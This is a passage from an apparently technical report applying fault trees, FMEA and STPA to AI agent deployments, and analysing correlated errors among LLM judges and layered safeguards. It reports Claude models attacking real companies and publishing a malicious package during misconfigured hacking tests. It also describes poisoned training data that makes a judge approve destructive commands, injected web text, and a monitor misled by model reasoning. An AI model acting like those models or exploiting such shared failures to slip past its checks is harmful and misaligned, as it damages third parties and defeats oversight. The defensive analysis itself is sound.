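A more detailed version of the earlier example will show how the list works. A coding agent proposes database commands. A rule layer blocks commands that match a list of forbidden patterns and passes the rest to an LLM judge, which approves each one or escalates it to a person, who sees only the escalated commands. A tool server executes approved commands and holds an administrator credential that also gives it access to the backups. One configuration file contains the forbidden patterns, the judge's instructions and a list of commands exempt from both checks. The unacceptable outcome is the irreversible loss of the data.

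The agent's mistakes count as initiating events, so the analyst starts by assuming that the agent has proposed a harmful command. Suppose the agent thinks it is clearing out an old test system, but its command would delete the production database and the backups.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst takes each component in turn, assumes that it fails in a particular way, and works out what follows. Ericson (1999), in training slides, calls FMEA "bottom up single thread analysis", which is close to a description of the single-failure criterion. The following table shows the results for the example.

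| Single failure | What happens to the harmful command | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer fails to block it | The judge escalates it and the person refuses | Safe |
| Judge would fail to escalate it | The rule layer blocks it first | Safe |
| Person would approve it | The rule layer blocks it first | Safe |
| Backups are unreadable | The rule layer blocks it | Safe |
| Configuration exempts it from the checks | The tool server runs it | Lost |
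| Attacker controls the tool server | The attacker deletes everything without it | Lost |

A fault tree runs in the other direction, which is why Xing and Amari, in a chapter on the method, call FMEA inductive and fault trees deductive. With the harmful command already proposed, the tree for the example is:

```
Database and backups destroyed  (OR)
|-- T: attacker controls the tool server
|-- Harmful command reaches the tool server  (OR)
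      |-- G: gate configuration exempts it from the checks
      |-- The checks let it through  (AND)
            |-- R: rule layer fails to block it
            |-- Judge and person let it through  (OR)
                  |-- J: judge fails to escalate it
                  |-- H: person approves it
```

In symbols, the company loses the data if T or G or (R and (J or H)). Multiplying out the last term gives four minimal cut sets: {T}, {G}, {R, J} and {R, H}. The first two have only one member each, so the example does not meet the criterion.

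{T} has one member because the tool server sits after all the checks and its credential reaches both copies of the data. {G} has one member because the same file controls both the rule layer and the judge. A setting in that file can make the gate skip both, even when they are working perfectly.

The tree also shows that no cut set contains all three checkers in the deployment diagram, which the FMEA table hides. The person reviews only the commands that the judge escalates, so a harmful command that passes the rule layer gets through if either the judge or the person allows it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rule layer misses one harmful command in 100, the judge misses one in 100, the person wrongly approves one escalated command in 10, and all three err independently. The chance that a harmful command passes is then 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 1.1 in 1,000. A perfect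 judge would only reduce it to 1 in 1,000. If the judge blocked suspicious commands outright instead of escalating them, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, but the agent would lose some legitimate work that a person would have released.

The cut sets depend on the assumptions behind them, and a developer who presents a short list of cut sets should present those too.

| Assumption | Minimal cut sets |
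|---|---|
| The command deletes the database and the backups | {T}, {G}, {R, J}, {R, H} |
| It deletes the database only, and someone regularly tests the backups (B: backups fail) | {T}, {G, B}, {R, J, B}, {R, H, B} |
| It deletes the database only, and nobody tests the backups | {T}, {G}, {R, J}, {R, H} |
| It deletes both, but the agent's error (A) counts as a failure | {T}, {A, G}, {A, R, J}, {A, R, H} |

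{T} appears in every row. {G} is absent when a tested backup survives the command, or when the analyst counts the agent's error as the single failure and so assumes that the configuration works.

The tree is also incomplete. An administrator who can both edit the configuration and use the credential is another cut set of size one. So is the credential itself, if the database accepts it from any machine. If the agent and the judge ran on the same model, the tree would need further regrouping. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* uses the term "undeveloped event" for a leaf whose causes nobody has analysed. Two such leaves can share a cause that the tree doesn't show, so an analyst who stops at "rule layer fails" and "judge fails" may never find the file that can cause both failures.

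Engineers have learned to use the two methods together. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing such calculations. NASA relied instead on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986, then began to use fault trees and probabilistic analysis more.

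### Losses with no broken part

Analysts usually use FMEA and fault trees to look for things that break. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe control actions instead. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for working engineers. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws who or what controls each process, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways: a controller does not give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or stops a safe one too soon or continues it too long.

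Thomas argues elsewhere that accidents can occur while a system operates exactly as its designers intended, without any component failure. This can happen in the database example. On Monday the agent proposes deleting the old backups to free space, and the judge approves because a new backup is due that night. An hour later the agent proposes rebuilding the main table from a source file, which is also reasonable as long as a backup exists. The source file turns out to be incomplete, and the data is lost even though the rule layer, judge and tool server all worked as specified.

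In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) use the term "mosaic actions" for sequences of harmless-looking steps that add up to a harmful whole. They recommend studying the interface between the agent and the rest of the system as well as the agent itself. One of their examples is a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that actually fires a cannon, where an agent that calls the tool has chosen correctly given what it knew.

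The single-failure criterion covers the Monday accident because its condition must hold even when nothing has failed. But an FMEA table has no row for the accident, and a fault tree includes it only if somebody thinks of it. An STPA analyst finds it by asking when "approve this deletion" would be unsafe, and answering that it would be unsafe when another command is about to need the backup.

STPA can also find missing components, because it treats people and procedures as controllers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to a system whose language models call outside software, and treats the data scientists' power to modify those models as a control action. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool for hazard analysis. The controllers are the language model, the layer that validates its output, the software that runs several models and takes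 a vote, the gate that releases reports, and the engineer on call. The hazards included a model call that nobody logged, governing principles that changed between runs, and a report released with unresolved validation errors. An analyst listing physical or software parts might have missed all three. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that older tools such as fault trees rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. This criticism also applies to the single-failure criterion.

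### Where an attacker can stand

For deliberate attacks, the analyst can check the list against the framework of Yang and colleagues, which distinguishes four starting positions for an attacker. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A user-level attacker works through an ordinary account. A member attacker controls one or more participating agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something they share, such as the coordinator, the stored state, the router or the defences.

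In the database example, someone who can edit the gate configuration is an infrastructure attacker. The tool server is harder to classify. If the company runs it, an attacker who takes it over also holds shared infrastructure, but if an outside supplier runs it, the same takeover starts from an external position. The damage is the same either way because the server holds the same credential. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that position alone does not determine what an attacker can do, so the list has to record each component's permissions as well as its place in the diagram.

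They also describe six interfaces where influence can cross from one part of a system to another. Following one database command through them is a quick test for omissions:

- Admission: a customer's support ticket enters the deployment and prompts the agent to act.
- Message transfer: the agent sends its proposed command, with an explanation, to the judge.
- State propagation: the agent saves a note that this kind of deletion is routine, and reads it again next week.
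- Authority transfer and action: the tool server uses its credential to run the command.
- Collective commitment: the separate approvals become one decision to proceed.
- Detection and intervention: something notices a bad action and stops or reverses it.

In the example, every safeguard acts before a command starts, so the last interface has no component that would detect a deletion in progress and stop it. The state interface is also unguarded, because nobody reviews the agent's notes.

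Yang and colleagues found many studies of attacks that spread between agents or manipulate group decisions, but little direct evidence on interference with shared resources and controls. They warn that central control may improve visibility but make its own failure more damaging. In the database example, both cut sets of size one involve shared resources or controls, where direct evidence is sparse.

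### What inventories reveal

Shared dependencies are common among agents on sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. Nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine let the customer choose between providers. Twenty support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Staufer and colleagues write that the reliance on a few models creates "potential single points of failure" through price changes, outages and declines in safety.

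That finding is about the market, and two companies don't share a component just because they use the same model. It matters within a single deployment when a buyer combines products. A company that buys an agent from one vendor and a monitoring service from another may get two products built on the same model, without either vendor's brochure mentioning it. Public documents often don't show whether two products share a component. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing, which isolates an agent from the rest of a computer system, for only 9 of the 30 agents. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms offered only a switch that stops every agent at once.

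Tool servers share dependencies too. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 public tool servers in June 2025 and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The sample exaggerates the concentration, because 150 of the 179 came from one commercial registry, Smithery, and all 56 of the reachable Smithery servers used Smithery's own hosting. But a company that took its tools from Smithery would have the same dependency. Most of those servers also relied on Smithery's central login system. Login requirements prevented Sohail from scanning 63 of the 76 servers for malicious tool descriptions, so a customer may have to connect to a tool before inspecting it.

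*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) finds "strong signs of supply-chain monoculture" inside the servers. Many servers use the same libraries, including those that check the format of incoming data, so a flaw in a shared safeguard could affect many tools at once.

Listing every library separately would be impractical. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulled in 11,508 software packages. The one-stroke rule shortens the list. A package that runs inside the tool server can generally do whatever the server can, so the row "attacker controls the tool server" already covers it. The analyst needs to trace only the packages that run in more than one component, since these can join components that look separate.

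Tracing them requires an inventory that records connections, and current inventories mostly don't. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains, and several tools now generate one for AI agents. *AgentFlow* (2026), which introduces its own tool, compares some of them. One listed 971 components and no explicit links between them. Another, from Cisco, listed 141 components and 22 links, mostly between agents and models. Such a list would include the rule layer, the judge and the configuration file but wouldn't show that the file controls both checks. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) identifies another missing element, a record of what the system is allowed to do. An analyst applying the single-failure criterion needs that record as much as the links.

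### An unlisted component

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected without either company's knowledge.

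Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name and reached a database of production records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

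The fault tree here is very short. The task was to attack, so the harmful action was already part of it, and the testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. The remaining safeguard was the network boundary, which depended on a setting. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. An analyst who listed the configuration as a component would have assumed that it was wrong and found that this fault alone was enough to cause the failure, which makes it a cut set of size one. Test runs were unlikely to reveal the fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

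The same misconfiguration also weakened the remaining restraint, the model's own judgement about what it should attack. The model had been told in its system prompt that everything it could reach was part of an exercise. Opening the network boundary made this false, so a model that found a real company's server had reason to think it was part of the exercise. The false prompt was a consequential failure, and a diagram with separate boxes for the network boundary and the system prompt would not have shown it.

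It is less certain how far the false statement explains the attacks. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and changed its assessment. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that the setting was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. So a true prompt might have stopped some of the attacks, but a designer could not have relied on the models' judgement as the second safeguard.

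The false belief could also spread to a monitor. When Anthropic later tested several of its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But one that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. If that monitor had been the only other safeguard, a single wrong setting would have opened the boundary and misled both the model and, through the model's reasoning, the monitor.

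Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check, and the component would then fail without anyone having changed it. Anthropic also now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a network fault gives the agent access, whereas the same fault can make the statement false.

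## Are copies of one model one component or several?

In the Anthropic incidents, one wrong network setting could mislead both a model and a monitor that read the model's reasoning. An agent and a judge that run on the same model can fail together even without an outside fault, because they share the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model responds.

The company with five agents in the previous section uses the same model in every role. When its software calls the planner and then the security checker, the provider runs the same weights twice on different text. Two identical pumps share a design, but they wear out at different rates, so one often keeps running after the other breaks. Copies of a model have identical weights that don't wear out, so a flaw in one copy is present in all of them.

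### What copies share and what can differ

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI roles in a software project can share: training data, base model, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Copies of one model always share the first three. They usually share a serving system too, meaning the computers and software that run the model for customers, so one outage stops them all.

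Copies can still differ in role, as when one is prompted to write database commands and another to judge whether a command is dangerous. They can also differ in context, the text each receives as input. Sampling can make two copies answer the same question differently, because the software draws each word at random from the probabilities that the model computes.

These differences give little protection against poisoned training data. Ghanem cites experiments in which a few crafted files led a code-completion model to suggest insecure code, and others showing that an attacker can poison web-scale datasets at modest cost. If a model learns from poisoned data that any command with the comment "expired test data" is safe, the agent may write such a command and the judge may let it through.

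A bad update also affects every role that uses the model, because they all change when the provider replaces the weights. A decline like GPT-4's on prime numbers would affect the coder and the reviewer on the same day. If the provider keeps old versions available, a company can keep the judge on one of them while it tries the new version in the agent. This protects against a bad update but not against a flaw that both versions inherited.

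Separate contexts help most against misleading inputs. If a web page contains text that tricks the agent, a judge that sees only the proposed command never reads that text. But if the judge also reads the agent's explanation, the agent may repeat the text there, and wording that persuades one copy is likely to persuade another. An attacker can also rent access to the same model and test wordings on it until one works.

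### Counting effective votes

Copies also share ordinary mistakes, and researchers can measure how much these mistakes overlap. They record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right, then compute the correlation between the records of each pair of judges. Independent errors would give a correlation of 0, and a correlation of 1 means the two judges are wrong on exactly the same cases.

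Suppose k judges have the same error rate, and r is the mean correlation between their errors. The share of judges that are wrong varies from case to case, and it varies more when they err together. If v is the variance of one judge's record, then:

```
Variance of the share wrong, k judges with correlation r:   (v / k) × (1 + (k - 1)r)
Variance of the share wrong, n independent judges:           v / n

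Setting the two equal:   n = k / (1 + (k - 1)r)
```

The result, n, is the number of effective votes. With nine judges and r = 0.391, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, which here is about 2.6, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured errors on 50 forecasting questions for four model families. The correlation between errors was 0.679 for runs of the same model and 0.396 for different models. Ten agents were therefore worth about 1.4 independent votes if they ran the same model and 2.2 if they ran different ones, so a copy adds something, but very little.

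Giving the copies different prompts does not remove this limit. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) models several agents that read the same source, and separates errors in the source from errors the agents make in reading it. Adding agents averages out only the reading errors specific to each agent. Errors in the source and reading errors that come from the shared model remain.

### Panels of different models

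The figures of nine judges and 0.391 come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, in which each item had labels from 100 people. A judge was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more likely of two explanations. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

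| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best judge only on MNLI, and that margin was within the noise. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. Kohli needed the answer key to identify the best judge, so a company would have to test its candidates on labelled cases before relying on a single judge.

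All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. A company that let an action through only on a unanimous vote might expect a much lower error rate.

Rewording the prompt or changing the sampling temperature barely changed the correlation on MNLI, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456. Whether two models came from the same company was also a poor predictor of their correlation. The correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and 0.435 between the two Meta models, not far above the cross-family mean of 0.389. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini.

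Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found weaker correlation among ten judges that chose the better of two responses. The judges were five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their mean correlation was 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different providers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority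 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

That last comparison illustrates a warning from Hossain and colleagues that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. In contrast, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, from seven model families with three prompts each, to check product descriptions. The judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet no single judge beat the panel. Three families with one prompt each scored 91.8%, and one family with three prompts scored 89.9%.

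Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured correlation on judging tasks, and none of their judges was guarding a real system. The correlation could be higher or lower when the task is to stop a destructive command, so neither 2.2 nor 3.5 should be used directly in a safety calculation.

### When every judge is wrong

A cut set requires all its members to fail on the same occasion, and the average correlation between pairs does not determine how often that happens. Suppose three judges face four equally common kinds of harmful command. All three miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Each judge then misses half of the commands, and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as if the judges were independent. So r is 0 and the formula gives three full votes. But all three together miss a quarter of the commands, whereas three independent judges would miss an eighth.

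*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures the effect for 67 models from 21 providers. On a mathematics benchmark, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

Hossain and colleagues created a case in which the average misled in a worse way. They relabelled some answers so that a group of judges with a shared bias got them wrong. As they raised the share of these answers to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the panel's apparent size rose from 3.4 votes to 6.0, but its majority decisions became less reliable. A designer who wants to know how often two safeguards fail together should therefore count their joint failures directly.

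### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system takes the majority's output. This can greatly improve reliability if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption. They gave 27 programmers at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran each version on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

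Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They used the original specification, five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. These 48 programs then ran on the same million inputs, and 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115.

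Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, Ron and colleagues found a mean of 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of the improvement comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, because the other two programs outvoted it in most of its groups. Without that program, the single-program mean would be about 173.

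The remaining 131 failures appear to have a common cause. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the published figures are consistent with all eighteen failing on the same 419 inputs. There are 5,406 groups with at least two of these programs. If each of those groups failed on the 419 inputs and no other group failed, the mean over all groups would be 131 failures. On this reading, voting removed the isolated faults but did not help when at least two of the three programs had the shared fault.

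Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared copies of one model with mixtures of models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs by the same model achieved 24% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and a vote among five programs by a mixture of models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. When they read the faulty code, they found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault, so two programs can be less different than a low measured overlap implies.

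### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee, whose work Ghanem summarises, explained why versions fail together even when their authors never communicate. Inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version written independently to the specification fails on input x. The average failure rate is E[θ], where E means the average over all inputs. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so:

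```
Chance that both fail  =  E[θ²]  =  (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

Independence would give only the first term. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two judges always catch the same 98% of harmful commands and each has a 50% chance of missing any of the other 2%. Each judge then misses 1% of harmful commands overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same command 0.01% of the time. The actual rate is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is fifty times as high, even though the judges don't communicate and neither causes the other to fail.

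*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) suggests that copies of a model fail together mainly because they find the same cases hard. Three copies of a model each tried to interpret a fellow player in the card game Hanabi, and all three were wrong at once far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. A calculation based only on the model's accuracy and how hard each player was to interpret predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate.

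Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI, or 14% with a finer division of the items. This seems to conflict with the results above, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item can be easy for people and hard for language models. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that controlling for which items were hard for small models left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged on their main dataset. A company therefore cannot identify the cases its judges are likely to get wrong together just by asking its staff which cases look difficult.

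### Do stronger models share more errors?

If models with similar training find the same inputs hard, buying a judge from another provider may help less than the company hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the study controlled for developer and architecture.

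This measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. A judge that can only approve or escalate can be wrong about a harmful command in only one way, by approving it, so for such judges it matters more how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure of how much more two models agree than chance would predict given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. A copy of the agent's own model is as similar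 to the agent as a judge can be, so it is a poor choice for the job.

Later work is divided on whether stronger models make more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found more shared errors among leading models than among small ones on their main dataset, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike in simulated financial markets. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. This is evidence that the models make similar errors, but not that the similarity increases with capability.

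Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in programming, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models because they avoided the simple mistakes that weaker models shared. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best of ten models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 questions, while the correlation within a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Kohli, however, had found Claude and Gemini to be the most correlated pair.

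How much strong models' errors overlap probably depends heavily on the task. Flaws in the tests may also contribute. If a benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, the best models will all be marked wrong on the same questions. The evidence does not support a general rule that stronger models share more errors, but a company cannot assume from it that two strong models from different providers err independently. There is much clearer evidence that copies of one model share errors. Even the strong models in the programming tests, whose failures differed from those of other models, consistently failed the same tests from one attempt to the next.

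### A grouping rule

This evidence supports treating copies of one model as a single common-cause group in a single-failure analysis, whatever their roles, prompts and sampling settings. Different models count as separate only to the extent that measurements show they fail independently.

A second copy of a model catches some errors. In the programming tests, voting among copies achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. A company can use a second copy for that benefit, but it should not count the copy as a separate safeguard, because a poisoned dataset or a bad update could defeat both copies.

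The second half needs measurement because names are a poor guide to whether models fail alike. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity. It recommends comparing the models' behaviour and checking the comparison against a relevant kind of failure.

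Ghanem proposes a suitable test for an agent and its judge. The company divides the rate at which the judge misses the agent's own harmful commands by the rate at which it misses harmful commands from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the earlier invented example, the judge missed one destructive command in 100, and the company lost its database about every 100 days. If the judge missed one in five of the agent's own destructive commands, the ratio would be 20 and the company would lose its database about every five days.

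The criterion requires a yes-or-no answer, but correlation is a matter of degree, so the company should decide before the test how high a joint miss rate it will accept. A low limit requires many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of an agent's harmful commands, the company needs to test about 3,000 such commands with no misses. It should repeat the test whenever either model changes. It should also have people try to write inputs that mislead both models, because an attacker will look for the rare cases that a random sample leaves out.

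Two models can belong in separate groups for one event and in the same group for another. A judge from a second provider is unaffected by an update to the agent's model, but it may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. The analyst can account for this by using the overlapping groups described earlier, one for each event.

### The database example with a shared model

Suppose the agent and the judge in the database example run on the same model. Two cut sets already fail the criterion: the compromised tool server and the faulty gate configuration. Apart from those, the company loses its data if the agent proposes the harmful command (A), the rule layer fails to block it (R), and either the judge fails to escalate it (J) or the person approves it (H).

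Assume also that the rule layer's list of forbidden patterns has a gap that no test would reveal. The gap lets the command through, so the analyst treats R as already present. Let M be a flaw in the shared model that makes the agent propose the command and the judge let it pass, such as the poisoned lesson about "expired test data". Let a and j be separate errors by the agent and the judge.

```
Data lost if:                A and R and (J or H)
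With R already present:      A and (J or H)
With A = a or M, J = j or M: (a or M) and (j or M or H)
                             = M or (a and j) or (a and H)
```

The minimal cut sets are {M}, {a, j} and {a, H}. A failure of the shared model, M, is enough by itself to lose the data. The person cannot prevent the loss, because the judge never escalates the command.

What a different judge would change depends on how the analyst treats the agent's mistake.

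| Agent and judge | Agent's mistake counts as the single failure | Agent's mistake is the initiating event |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, with separation supported by measurement | {A, J}, {A, H} | {J}, {H} |
| Same model | {M}, {a, j}, {a, H} | {j}, {H}, and M causes the loss with no further failure |

Changing the judge's model is enough for this part of the deployment to pass the weaker rule (middle column), but not the stricter one. With the rule layer open, one miss by the judge or one wrong approval by the person still loses the data. Sharing model M makes this worse because M produces both the agent's mistake and the judge's miss, so the data is lost before the analyst adds a single failure.

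Closing the gap in the rule layer helps under both rules. If the company tests the layer against commands of this kind and it blocks them, the analyst no longer has to assume R. The loss then requires both M and R, even though the agent and the judge still share a model.

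## Do different layers of protection fail independently?

Once the company in the database example closes the gap in its rule layer, it relies on that layer and the judge failing on different commands. AI developers make a similar assumption on a larger scale when they use several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth.

### The case for layers

Dung and Mai (2025) compare one good safety technique with ten worse ones in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Suppose harm occurs only when every technique in use fails. One technique that fails one time in 100 then leaves a 1% chance of harm. If they fail independently, ten techniques that each fail one time in ten leave a chance of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, which is 100 million times lower.

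The argument for adding independent safeguards is strongest for catastrophic harms, where a 1% chance is far too high and no known safeguard comes close to the reliability needed. Making one safeguard ten times as reliable may take years of research, but adding an independent one that fails one time in ten gives the same improvement immediately. The new safeguard can be inexpensive and perform poorly overall, as long as it catches most of what the others miss.

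Dung and Mai also consider the opposite case, in which all ten techniques always fail on the same occasions. The chance of harm then stays at one in ten, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

Official advice on AI safety relies on layers of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts that involved 30 countries, recommends layers of independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together greatly reduce infection. Its diagram shows slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up, and according to its caption, layering "can offer much stronger protection". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the previous edition, lists four layers: training, safeguards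 in the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

According to the 2026 report, several developers' safety frameworks also refer to defence in depth. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind invokes it against misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core safety principle. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, that OpenAI planned to treat new models as potentially "high" risk and to reduce the risk with a "layered safety stack". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the usual reason for layering safeguards, that no single one has proved sufficient.

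The comparison with infection control works partly because vaccines and masks act by different means. Someone whose vaccine didn't work is no more likely to have a badly fitting mask. A developer has to measure whether two AI safeguards fail as independently as that.

### How much a shared cause costs

Nuclear analysts describe shared risk with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) gives the simplest version, in which a component with failure probability Q fails from a common cause with probability βQ and from an independent cause with probability (1 - β)Q. This version assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail.

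Two layers therefore fail together if the common cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons. For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions:

```
Both miss  =  βQ + ((1 - β)Q)²

β = 0:      0     +  0.10²   =  0.0100   (1%)
β = 0.1:    0.01  +  0.09²   =  0.0181   (about 1.8%)
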